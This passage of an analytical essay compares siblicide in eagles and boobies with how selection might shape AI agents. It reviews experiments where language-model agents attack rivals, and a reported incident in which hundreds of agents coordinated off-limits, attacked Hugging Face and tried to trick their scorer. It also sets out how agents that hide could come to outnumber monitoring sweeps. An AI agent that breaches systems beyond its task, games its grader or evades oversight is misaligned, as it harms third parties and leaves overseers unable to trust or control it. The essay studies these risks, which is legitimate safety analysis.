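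Since 2004, a project in the German state of Brandenburg has removed the second egg or chick in early June. *Jungvogelmanagement* (Bergmanis, Börner and colleagues, 2012) describes how keepers hatched the eggs in an incubator and raised the chicks singly under red lamps. At about 12 days old, the chicks moved to outdoor aviaries, where two shared an artificial nest, separated by a sheet of clear plastic. Once the dangerous period had passed, at about day 30 to 40, they could live together without the sheet. The length of this period varies by species. African fish eagles may stop attacking after four to six weeks, while Verreaux's eagles can go on until they leave the nest.

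In 2007 and 2008 the team placed the older chicks in wild nests, where eagle parents finished raising them. From 2009 it released them from a station that kept providing food, which let it raise far more birds. Between 2007 and 2011, 57 young fledged naturally in Brandenburg and the project added 64, including 50 from nests in Latvia. By 2024 the project had released 184 birds (Meyburg 2024, *Jungvogelmanagement beim Schreiadler Clanga pomarina in Brandenburg 2024*). That year it released 23, while wild nests produced only 17. Nests that lost a junior to the project raised as many young as before, as expected if the junior had almost no chance there.

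Fledging is only the start, because most young eagles die on their first migration. Studies with satellite transmitters give mixed results for rescued birds.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Six young eagles tracked in 2007 | Juniors survived as well as seniors |
| 2009, juniors moved from Latvia | 2 of 12 returned |
| 2009, chicks hatched in Germany | 25 percent of 8 returned |

*Cainism, nestling management in Germany in 2004-2007 and satellite tracking of juveniles* (Meyburg, Graszynski and colleagues, 2012) reports the first result, which is encouraging but comes from very few birds. The difference in the 2009 figures, from *Migrating young eagles follow adults*, is smaller than the change a single bird would make. The routes are more informative. Only one of the eight chicks hatched in Germany died on the outward migration, and these birds followed experienced adults across the Bosphorus.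 Many of the Latvian chicks died searching for a way over land, and drowning was the most common known cause of death among rescued birds in the German project. A rescued junior can apparently be as capable as its sibling and still die because it has no adult to follow.

Survival is poor for wild birds as well. *Apparent survival and population turnover in a long-lived generalist raptor* estimates that 21 percent of birds in one ringed population survive their first year. At that rate, about 13 of the 64 birds added by 2011 would have lived to age one. One Latvian male returned to the release site at age two and raised a chick nearby three years later. Earlier modeling suggested that two or three extra fledglings a year could reverse the decline in Brandenburg, and the number of pairs there has risen slightly since 2015, to 31. Meyburg, who has worked on these rescues for decades, says only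 that the project may have contributed, and other protection measures were under way at the same time. Wild nests in Brandenburg produced only 12 young in 2025, according to Rare Bird Alert's *German Lesser Spotted Eagle population edges upwards*.

### Noticing in time, being able to act, and gaining by it

To prevent a killing, a defender must notice the danger in time and be able to stop the attacker. A lioness can notice the danger when she hears a strange roar, but a langur mother often can't when an attack lasts seconds. Defenses that work without watching, such as a steep nest or a male's doubt about paternity, avoid this problem. A group of lionesses can sometimes stop an attacker, but a single macaque mother can do so only occasionally.

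A protector must also gain enough from trying to prevent a killing. In the cichlid *Neolamprologus pulcher*, breeders defend the group against intruders more than their helpers do, and the dominant fish whose position the intruder threatens defends most. Nazca booby parents fail this condition more clearly than the others, because they may have many more seasons in which to breed. The German eagle team intervenes solely to gain an extra fledgling, so a month of hand-feeding is worth the effort.

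## Whether the same selection acts on AI agents

The eagle keepers in Brandenburg choose which chicks to rescue, which affects which birds live to breed. People have far more control over AI agents, which are programs that use AI models to take actions toward a goal over many steps. Developers train the models, and companies and users decide how many copies to run and when to stop them. If selection acts on AI agents, people do much of the selecting, and they may favor very different behavior than natural selection did when it produced siblicide in boobies and infanticide in langurs.

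### What would count as variation, inheritance and copying

Selection on AI agents would need variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction, as selection on animals does. Writers on AI usually take these conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin, whose 1970 statement of them doesn't mention genes and so can apply to software.

AI agents can differ in their weights (the numbers a model learns in training), instructions, memory and tools. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list sources of variation, including fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), merging models, and agents that modify themselves. They also list what can persist from one agent to the next, such as prompts, memories, tools, code and adapters (small sets of weights added to a model).

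Writers disagree about whether AI meets the conditions for selection. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues that modern AI does not naturally have heritable variation, because many models are monolithic and can't generate it. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) argues that AI already meets the conditions, because people copy models that differ and reuse the ones that perform well. Both can be right. A thousand copies of one model with the same instructions are alike, so there are no differences for selection to act on. But the models in use around the world do vary, and people keep modifying them.

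An agent can leave something like descendants in four ways.

| How a variant spreads | What later agents inherit | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Someone runs more copies | The same weights, often with the same instructions | Customers and the companies that serve them |
| A developer reuses its weights in training | Weights changed by further training or merging | Developers, including hobbyists who modify published models |
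| A competitor imitates its design | Instructions, tools or methods, without the weights | Competing developers |
| The agent copies itself | Whatever it copies | Nobody, if no person supervises it |

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models selection on running copies of AI systems, which it calls instances. An instance earns revenue or attention that can fund more instances, and its offspring are the instances that continue into the next cycle. The paper estimates that 25 to 120 AI generations currently pass per human generation. A tendency with a 5 percent advantage per AI generation would grow elevenfold relative to its alternative in fifty AI generations. If a human generation lasts 30 years, that would take between 12.5 and 60 years.

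AI agents can also inherit what earlier agents learned, which booby chicks can't. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls this Lamarckian evolution, after the theory that parents pass on traits they acquire during life. Suppose an agent finishes a job faster by stopping another agent and records the method in its memory. Every later agent that receives a copy of that memory gets the method too, before any selection has taken place.

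For selection to act, copying must also depend on the inherited trait. Suppose a company runs 100 agents with slightly different instructions, and 10 of them finish more work because they shut down other agents and use their computing time. If the company restarts all 100 each month with their original instructions, the aggressive agents do more work but leave no extra copies. If it instead keeps the instructions of the 50 agents that finished the most work and runs two copies of each, the number of aggressive agents can grow from 10 to 100 in four months. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, as long as the managers measure finished work and overlook how the agents finished it.

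In his 2026 essay *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that today's language models don't face this kind of selection. He says a deployed model gains nothing by deceiving people, because its future copying doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. He quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who writes that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures".

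This is a good description of a model that a developer trains once and then only runs, although customers still decide how many copies are worth running. It fits less well with Continual Harness, a system that Rana and Singh describe. In that system, an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a long run, and the underlying model can be updated at the same time, so what the agent does in use affects what later versions inherit.

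### Why Hendrycks expects selfish agents

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that natural selection will favor selfish AI agents. In his view, AI agents will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection because many different agents will exist, new ones will resemble earlier ones, and some will spread faster than others. Competing companies and militaries will adopt the agents that work best. An agent that breaks the law when it can avoid getting caught has more options than one that never breaks it, so it will sometimes do better. Competition will also push people to hand over more decisions to agents and check fewer of them. He expects that after many rounds of selection, the most successful agents will deceive people, seek power and resist being shut down.

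Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behavior that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. One of his examples is the male lion that kills other males' cubs.

Hendrycks is mainly concerned with what AI agents will do to people. He expects selection for helping kin to make agents favor each other, because they resemble each other far more than they resemble humans. He also warns that unrestrained evolution could leave AIs in perpetual conflict. Both could happen, since animals help close kin and kill unrelated rivals, but he does not work out when one agent would gain by removing another.

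The claim that competition rewards selfishness is the doubtful step in the argument. A company wants an agent that earns it money, which is different from an agent that makes more copies of itself. The two coincide only where the people who choose agents can't see, or don't mind, how the agents get their results.

### Domestication as the alternative

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that AI would have no reason to develop a drive to dominate, because natural selection had not shaped it. Boudry and Friederich report two replies in *The Selfish Machine?*. Hendrycks replies that selection does act on AI. The other reply, known as instrumental convergence, does not depend on selection. An agent with almost any goal is more likely to reach it if it keeps running and has more resources, so a capable agent may protect itself and gather resources as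 a means to its goal.

Boudry adds to LeCun's case that people have selected chess computers for playing strength for decades without making them harder to control. This shows that a program can become more able without developing a wish to dominate. It is weaker evidence about agents that can run commands and manage other programs, since a chess program has no opportunity to act outside its game.

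Boudry and Simon Friederich, also a philosopher, accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions. They object that these conditions can be met whether selection is blind or directed by people, and that Hendrycks moves from this minimal definition to the blind selection that typically produces selfish animals. People who control an animal's reproduction can select for unselfish behavior instead. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from breeding. Developers likewise decide which AI systems to build, modify and release, and they try to weed out those that seem selfish or deceitful.

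Unlike most biological evolution, AI development mixes lineages, because developers borrow improvements from each other's systems. Developers can also make large changes at once because they partly understand what a change will do. Both practices make slow selection for small differences in aggression less important.

Boudry and Friederich also doubt that market competition always makes products more dangerous. Air travel and nuclear power became safer while companies competed, because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. They acknowledge that AI has far more uses and possible failures, and that its developers understand it less well, but reply that breeders also worked for centuries without understanding inheritance.

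Domesticated agents are not necessarily safe. People bred some dogs to fight, and armies may want AI systems that are good at attacking. Owners may also compete with each other through their agents. A company might select for agents that take customers from a competitor's agents, and an agent that disabled the competitor's agents could score well. Domestication would then favor agents that both obey their owner and attack rivals.

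Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems would be dangerous if they "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money. They agree with Hendrycks that many generations of such competition would probably produce agents that seek dominance and resist being switched off. The two sides disagree more about whether blind selection will happen than about what it would do.

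### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* summarizes their examples. In Tierra, a closed digital world, programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasitic programs evolved among them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a newer system, takes a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests the result.

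The biologists see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step toward an ecosystem. Boudry considers it breeding, because whether an agent reproduces depends mostly on coding tests that people chose. He seems to be right about this system. Its agents would evolve to remove one another only if that raised their test scores.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also object that nobody controls all the breeding. Anyone can modify a model whose weights are public, and a platform may select for engagement even if the developer selected for docility. Boudry replies that thousands of independent farmers bred crops and dogs, and that breeders with different aims are less likely to converge on one selfish type. This is a good answer about the average agent, but a single group of breeders that rewards aggression could still produce an aggressive line, as the breeders of fighting dogs did.

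In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that even careful breeding can go wrong, because people can judge complex systems only by their behavior and may miss rare failures. Suppose an agent attacks a rival in one task out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 tasks would miss this about 90 percent of the time, yet the agent would attack about 100 times in a million tasks. Boudry answers that dog breeders also judged animals by behavior alone. But a breeder would rarely have produced a million copies of a dog before noticing a rare fault.

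Attempts at control can have a similar flaw. The biologists argue that imperfect containment favors whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. As an invented example, suppose each sweep for unauthorized agents removes 90 percent of ordinary ones and 50 percent of those that hide well. Each sweep then makes the good hiders five times as common relative to the others. If they begin as one agent in 1,000, they make up about three-quarters of the survivors after five sweeps. This can happen without anyone designing agents to hide, but the agents must be able to copy themselves and pass on the ability to hide.

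The biologists cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They grant that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution" but say it could allow a transition to uncontrolled evolution. Boudry expects such outbreaks to resemble the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, with no permanent winner. Neither side has measured how quickly self-copying agents would evolve outside a laboratory, so any estimate of how close the danger is depends on judgment. Rana and Singh propose instead to watch for specific warning signs and to require developers to record each agent's lineage. These records would show whether an aggressive tendency was spreading.

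### Scarcity as a fixed computing budget

None of these works calculates when one AI agent would gain by stopping another or deleting the files it needs, so applying the conditions from animals to agents is an inference.

For AI agents, computing power can take the place of food. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports the biologists' warning that AI systems and people already share limited energy, computing power and data. For two agents, the closest equivalent to a nest is a fixed budget, such as a set number of processor hours. *S* is the chance that an agent continues into the next cycle if it has the budget to itself, *T* is its chance if it shares the budget with a rival, and *J* is the rival's chance if the agent spares it.

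As in a nest, an agent gains little by removing a rival if the budget is large enough for both. But a company can buy more computing power, whereas a booby can bring back only so many fish. Like the parent, the company wants both agents to continue whenever *T* + *J* is greater than *S*. Unlike most booby parents, it can easily enforce this by giving each agent a share that the other can't reach.

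### Kinship as shared inheritance

In the earlier example, *S* was 0.60, *T* was 0.40 and *J* was 0.30, so removing the rival raised the survivor's chance by 0.20. Agents that are copies of each other have a relatedness (*r*) of 1, and agents with no shared inheritance have an *r* of 0. The table gives the net effect on the remover's inclusive fitness, first if the attack does the remover no harm and then if it lowers the remover's chance by 0.06.

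| Rival | *r* | Loss through the rival (*rJ*) | Net effect, free attack | Net effect, attack costs 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy | 1 | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| A full sibling, for comparison | 0.5 | 0.15 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| An unrelated agent | 0 | 0 | +0.20 | +0.14 |

Selection would favor tolerance between copies. Between unrelated agents it would favor removal whenever the gain exceeds the cost of the attack.

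Copies can still do better with one fewer if the budget is very small. But clones share a single threshold, so whenever one copy would gain by removing another, the other would also gain by shutting itself down. Selection would therefore not favor fighting over which copy should stop.

Relatedness between agents depends on the trait. If a tendency to attack comes from an agent's instructions and not its weights, two agents are related for that trait when they share copied instructions, whether or not they run the same model. An *r* of 1 also matters only when other lineages compete for the budget. If every agent is a copy with the same instructions, nothing heritable varies, so selection can't favor either attack or tolerance.

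### Replacement as the capture of tasks and users

An agent that disables a rival might gain the rival's tasks or users, much as a langur male gains matings by killing an infant. The three tests that researchers apply to infanticide carry over fairly well:

- The victim must not share the attacker's inherited traits. An agent from a competing developer is the clearest case.
- The user must become available sooner. If users can switch agents at any time, the attacker saves little by removing the one they have. A user with a long contract is more like a langur mother with a young infant.
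- The attacker must get the user afterward. If five other agents are equally likely to replace the victim, the attacker gets only a fifth of the benefit on average.

Suppose an agent will serve its user for another 24 months before a newer model replaces it. A rival agent's user is under contract for 10 more months, and disabling the rival would give the agent a one-in-four chance of serving that user for those months, an average gain of 2.5 months of use. If the company removes the attacker whenever it discovers an attack, the agent also risks its own 24 months. The attack then increases the agent's expected use only if the chance of discovery is below about 9 percent. Even then, selection favors attacking only if extra use leads people to make more copies of that agent or train later agents from it.

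For AI agents, supervision may matter more than either the value of the user or the chance of gaining that user. A supervisor can remove an agent, whereas a male langur that kills an infant has no supervisor to remove him.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Copies of a model share the same weights, but they may work against each other if their users give them opposite instructions. Among animals, relatedness favors tolerance only where selection has had time to act on how they treat their kin. Copies of a model can be identical without any such history, and they may have no reliable way to recognize each other. It may also be unclear what counts as the individual. According to Drexler, a system may start dozens of models for short tasks, with no lasting, unified entity. By contrast, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* considers the case in which all instances of a lineage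 act together.

Unlike a dead chick, a stopped AI agent can be restarted from its saved files. If someone restarts it within minutes, it loses almost nothing, and its attacker gains only a few minutes of extra computing time. Both terms in the condition for killing are then close to zero, so attacking isn't worthwhile if it harms the attacker even slightly. Stopping an agent is more like killing it if the attacker also deletes the saved files or if nobody restores the agent. Whoever controls the backups therefore has much of the power to decide whether killing benefits the attacker.

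Developers can also remove the attacker and change its successors. Boudry points out that companies retrain models that seem deceptive and select against the behavior in later releases. A parent booby can't do this to the next generation of chicks. But developers can act only against attacks they notice, which is the same weakness the biologists describe. Selection that removes conspicuous attackers but misses discreet ones would make the discreet ones more common.

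Agents may also be able to bargain. A senior Nazca booby chick might kill its junior partly because the junior could later attack it and can't promise not to. Two agents could agree to divide computing time or take turns, and an operator could enforce the agreement. Without enforcement, agents might not keep the agreement, since an agent near the end of its task might have little to lose by breaking it.

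An agent that can plan could also remove another agent without any selection for doing so. If it needs more computing time to finish a task, it might work out that stopping another agent would free some. This would be instrumental convergence, which Boudry and Friederich distinguish from Darwinian arguments. It could happen the first time anyone ran the agent, even if none of its ancestors had gained by doing the same. A narrow goal can be enough, because the plan requires only the goal of finishing the task. Boudry thinks that current systems have only narrow, programmed goals, which would make such a plan less likely to extend beyond the task.

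A single attack therefore can't show that selection is at work, just as a single dead infant couldn't show it in langurs. Researchers would need to find that agents differ in their tendency to remove rivals, that later agents inherit the difference, and that people or the agents themselves make more copies of the aggressive ones because of what they gained by attacking. Researchers could also give the same task to earlier and later versions in a lineage. If the tendency rose over generations even when removing a rival no longer helped with the task, planning alone would be a poor explanation.

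## How AI agents have treated rivals in experiments and in use

An experiment on a single generation of AI agents can show whether they will kill a rival, but not whether selection produced that behavior. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) reports such experiments on eight language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Agents that can share, reproduce and kill

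The agents live on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. At each step, a language model receives a description of an agent's surroundings and chooses the agent's next action. Moving uses 2 units of energy and standing still uses 1. An agent gains 50 units when it reaches a food source and dies when it runs out of energy. An agent can also give energy to a nearby agent, use 150 units to produce a new agent, or kill a neighbor and take its energy.

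The prompt (the text that describes the situation to the model) presents each agent as something like an animal, though it sets no goal and doesn't instruct the agents to survive. It includes the agent's age, parent and descendants, a warning that it can die, and a request for its "thoughts and feelings". It also presents killing as an ordinary option: agents can "attack and kill other agents in your local view to get their energy". The researchers saw similar behavior in preliminary runs that replaced "attack and kill" with "attack", but every version listed attacking as an action, so the experiments don't show whether an agent would think of killing a rival on its own.

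In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini agents could reproduce but not attack or share. Their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps without any instruction to reproduce. In another, agents could do all three, but they could reproduce only while there were fewer than 60 of them. Over 1,000 steps, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents tended to share less when they attacked more. GPT-4.1-mini agents often tried to reproduce and rarely shared.

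The limit of 60 resembles a burrow with room for a fixed number of young, because an agent that kills another makes room for its own offspring. If agents took this into account, they should attack more often when the grid is full. Masumori and Ikegami don't test this or report whether agents spared their own parents and descendants, although the prompt named these relatives.

### Two agents and no food

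The researchers then placed two agents on neighboring squares, each with 20 units of energy, on a grid without food. They ran the trials once with the usual prompt and once with an added sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. In a separate test, they told a single agent to fetch a treasure beyond a poisonous area and warned that it would soon die if it entered the area.

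| Model | Attacked, usual prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Gave energy, usual prompt | Obeyed despite the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
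| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |

Some attackers announced their attacks. One messaged its neighbor, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Another wrote that its neighbor had already attacked it, so some of the attacks may have been retaliation. In many trials the two agents searched for food together until both ran out of energy.

Suppose that a killer gets all of its victim's energy and uses none in the attack. An agent with 20 units can move 10 squares before it dies, and one with 40 units can move 20. If food is rare, so that each new square adds about the same small chance of finding some, the killer's chance of survival alone (*S*) is twice its chance beside a living neighbor (*T*). The neighbor's chance (*J*) equals *T*. The condition for siblicide is that the gain from killing, *S* − *T*, is greater than *rJ*, where *r* is relatedness. Here the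 gain is greater for any relatedness below 1 and equal for copies, so selection would favor killing a stranger or even a full sibling, but not a copy.

The paper lists its results by model, so both agents in a trial presumably ran the same one. If so, GPT-4o agents usually attacked copies of themselves, which selection on copies would not favor. But the prompt didn't identify the neighbor as a copy, and no selection had taken place. Even in the experiments where agents reproduced, all agents in a run apparently had the same model and instructions. They differed in energy, position and memory, but the paper describes no heritable differences among them.

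Their tendency to attack must therefore have come from the models' training and the prompt. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that people's writing is full of reasoning about survival and that models absorb it by learning to predict text. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why five of the eight models never attacked in the two-agent trials, since all eight learned from large amounts of human writing. The models may differ because of the further training each developer gave them, which the experiment could not examine.

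### Six trials and one added sentence

The paper doesn't give the number of trials per model, but every percentage in the two-agent test is a multiple of one sixth, and the averages also fit six trials. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 agents made 0.333 gifts per trial with a standard deviation of 0.816, which is what six trials give if one had two gifts and the others had none.

With so few trials, even large differences are uncertain. GPT-4o's attack rates of 83.3 and 16.7 percent would mean five attacks in six trials with one prompt and one in six with the other. If the sentence about a game had no effect, a gap at least that wide would still occur about 8 percent of the time. A model that never attacked in twelve trials, six with each prompt, might still attack sometimes. A model that attacks in a fifth of such situations would make no attacks in twelve trials about 7 percent of the time.

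Masumori and Ikegami interpret GPT-4o's drop in attacks when the prompt mentions a game as a sign that its aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct, which a game does not arouse. The drop would also occur if the model simply produces the behavior that usually goes with the scene in the prompt. In stories, starving strangers often fight, and players in a game often have other aims. The paper's table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's attack rate falling from 50 percent to zero when the prompt mentions a game. One passage in the text reports the reverse, but another gives 50 percent for the usual prompt, so the table is probably right.

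The researchers' table gives little support for their conclusion that larger models are more aggressive, or for their warning that the problem may grow as AI improves. Four of the eight models are the larger ones in their families (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and two of these never attacked. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, attacked as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro with the usual prompt. The developer seems to matter at least as much as size, since both Google models attacked and neither Anthropic model did. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, so these rates may not hold for newer ones.

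The poison test is also evidence against a single survival instinct. When the path to the treasure was safe, every model except GPT-4o-mini obeyed in all trials, so the lower rates in the table are mostly due to the poison. If one survival drive explained the behavior in both tests, the models that killed a neighbor should also have refused to walk into poison. Only GPT-4o usually did both. Gemini 2.5 Pro agents attacked in half of the trials with a neighbor but always obeyed the order to cross the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku agents avoided the poison in two-thirds of the trials but usually gave energy away when starving.

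Researchers could test the logic of siblicide more closely by varying the food supply from none to plenty and counting attacks at each level. Facultative killers should attack less as food increases, whereas an agent that attacks because the prompt mentions killing might attack at every level. Researchers could also pair an agent with its parent, its offspring or a stranger, giving the agents the same energy each time. To study selection, they would have to give agents different instructions and let them pass these on to their offspring.

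### Strategies that pass from one generation to the next

Language-model agents have evolved this way in a game about cooperation. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a donor game, in which one agent gives up some of its resources and its partner receives twice that amount. Everyone ends up richer if all agents give generously, but each agent does better in the short run by keeping what it has. No two agents meet twice, so a generous agent can gain only if later partners reward its reputation. A donor sees what its partner gave in the previous round, what that partner's own partner had given before, and so on for up to three rounds.

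Each agent starts by writing a one-sentence strategy. After 12 rounds, the six agents with the most resources survive, and six new ones replace the rest. The new agents receive the survivors' strategies and scores and are told to modify this advice to create their own strategies. This repeats for 10 generations. Strategies vary because the model's output is partly random, so the game meets all three conditions for selection. People chose the criterion for survival, so this is selective breeding rather than selection in an open ecosystem.

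The researchers ran the game five times with each of three models from 2024. Cooperation rose strongly in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell slightly in all five with GPT-4o. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, it showed little lasting change because it collapsed in several runs that had looked promising.

In the three Claude runs that succeeded, the first generation gave away 50, 53 and 54 percent of its resources on average. In the two that failed, it gave away 44 and 47 percent. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society of agents needs a minimum level of early generosity to escape mutual selfishness. These results fit that idea, but even if early generosity didn't matter, there would be a one in ten chance that the three most generous starts were also the three successful runs.

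The strategies became more elaborate over the generations. One Claude agent in the first generation opened by donating 40 percent and then roughly copied the generosity of recent donors. An agent in the tenth generation opened with 62 percent, weighted the behavior of three previous donors differently, and had a separate rule for partners that had just given less than 24 percent. Information about earlier rounds seems to matter, because cooperation among the Claude agents rose less when the researchers let donors see only one round back.

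It is less clear that selection caused the increase. In the most successful Claude run, the surviving agents were more generous than the discarded ones in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. But new Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had received, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. A model that tends to make any advice kinder when rewriting it would raise cooperation even if the survivors were picked at random. To separate the effect of selection from that of rewriting, the researchers propose comparing new agents' strategies against a fixed population. Another way would be to choose the survivors at random in some runs and see whether cooperation still rose.

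No agent in this game could kill another, but in a second version donors could spend one unit to destroy two of a partner's. Because only the top half survived, an agent could in principle use this to push a competitor down the ranking. With 12 agents, this would seldom work. An agent that spends 11 units destroys 22 of its partner's, so it gains 11 on its partner but loses 11 relative to each of the other ten. An agent just below the cutoff might still overtake the one just above it.

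With only two agents, the same attack would always give the attacker an advantage, because it would lose 11 units while its only competitor would lose 22. Siblicide likewise benefits the killer more in a small brood.

Gemini agents punished their partners in 14.29 percent of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65 percent and Claude agents in 0.06 percent. The Gemini agents' average resources dropped sharply, which shows that agents may harm each other often even when it makes nearly everyone poorer. More of the Claude runs improved in this version than in the original game. Since Claude agents almost never punished, any benefit must have come from the possibility of punishment or, with only five runs, from chance. Vallinder and Hughes do not report whether the heavy punishers were more likely to survive, so it is unclear whether selection favored harming others or worked against it.

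The experiment also used the same model for all agents in a run, whereas agents built on different models compete in the real world. It tested only one game, a famous one, and a model's training data may include a great deal about how people play it. Still, the results refute the idea that every language model will evolve cooperation when selection allows it. They also show that selection for individual success need not produce selfish agents when later partners can see how an agent behaved.

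### Cooperation in the attack on Hugging Face

AI agents cooperated on a much larger scale in July 2026, without anyone arranging it. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it.

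The agents cooperated in a setting that gave them little to compete for. Each had its own task, and one agent's success did not prevent another's. A trick that fooled the scorer could help them all. Under the condition for siblicide, an agent would have gained almost nothing by removing another and would have lost a source of useful information. The incident is therefore poor evidence about what the same agents would do if only one of them could succeed. They did share some infrastructure and developed signals such as HOLD and VETO to stay out of each other's way, but coordination sometimes broke down into conflict.

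Some agents risked failing their own tasks in experiments that could help other agents. In one kind of experiment, an agent disabled the program it was supposed to hack, to see whether the system would replace it with an easier version. If the system didn't, the agent would almost certainly fail. Other agents recruited for the experiments, looking for agents with little of their budget left. One recruiter told an agent that the experiment could save "hundreds" and would cause it "NO scoring value loss", because the agent had already seen an answer in a way that it believed would disqualify it.

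The argument has the form of Hamilton's rule with a cost close to zero, much like O'Connor's case of a chick that gains by dying. But the recruiter made this case in words, and the agents didn't need a history of selection to act on it. They ran several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, so they weren't all copies of one another. Wijk and colleagues report that agents joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

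This willingness had limits in a case described in Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). An agent wrote "We should obey collective" in its reasoning, but tried to delay before running an experiment that would make its own task fail. The article also reports that Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, was struck by the agents' focus on collective efforts over individual goals.

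About ten hours after the board began, a newer agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder. The founder freely gave the newcomer a file of its research so far, and the newcomer went on to coordinate hundreds of agents, sending about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. However, the newcomer wasn't a newer model that OpenAI planned to run in the founder's place, and an agent facing that kind of replacement would have more to lose by helping.

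The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 long transcripts, far too much to read in their six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the material, although it was one of the models that had taken part. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught one. The search could also have missed small acts of sabotage between agents, but it is hard to doubt that large joint projects existed.

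Training may have encouraged the cooperation. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May 2026. If agents that shared information scored higher, and training strengthened whatever produced high scores, later versions would have been more inclined to cooperate. That would resemble selection for helping, even though nobody had chosen helpfulness between agents as a goal. Wijk and colleagues could not test this because their investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training.
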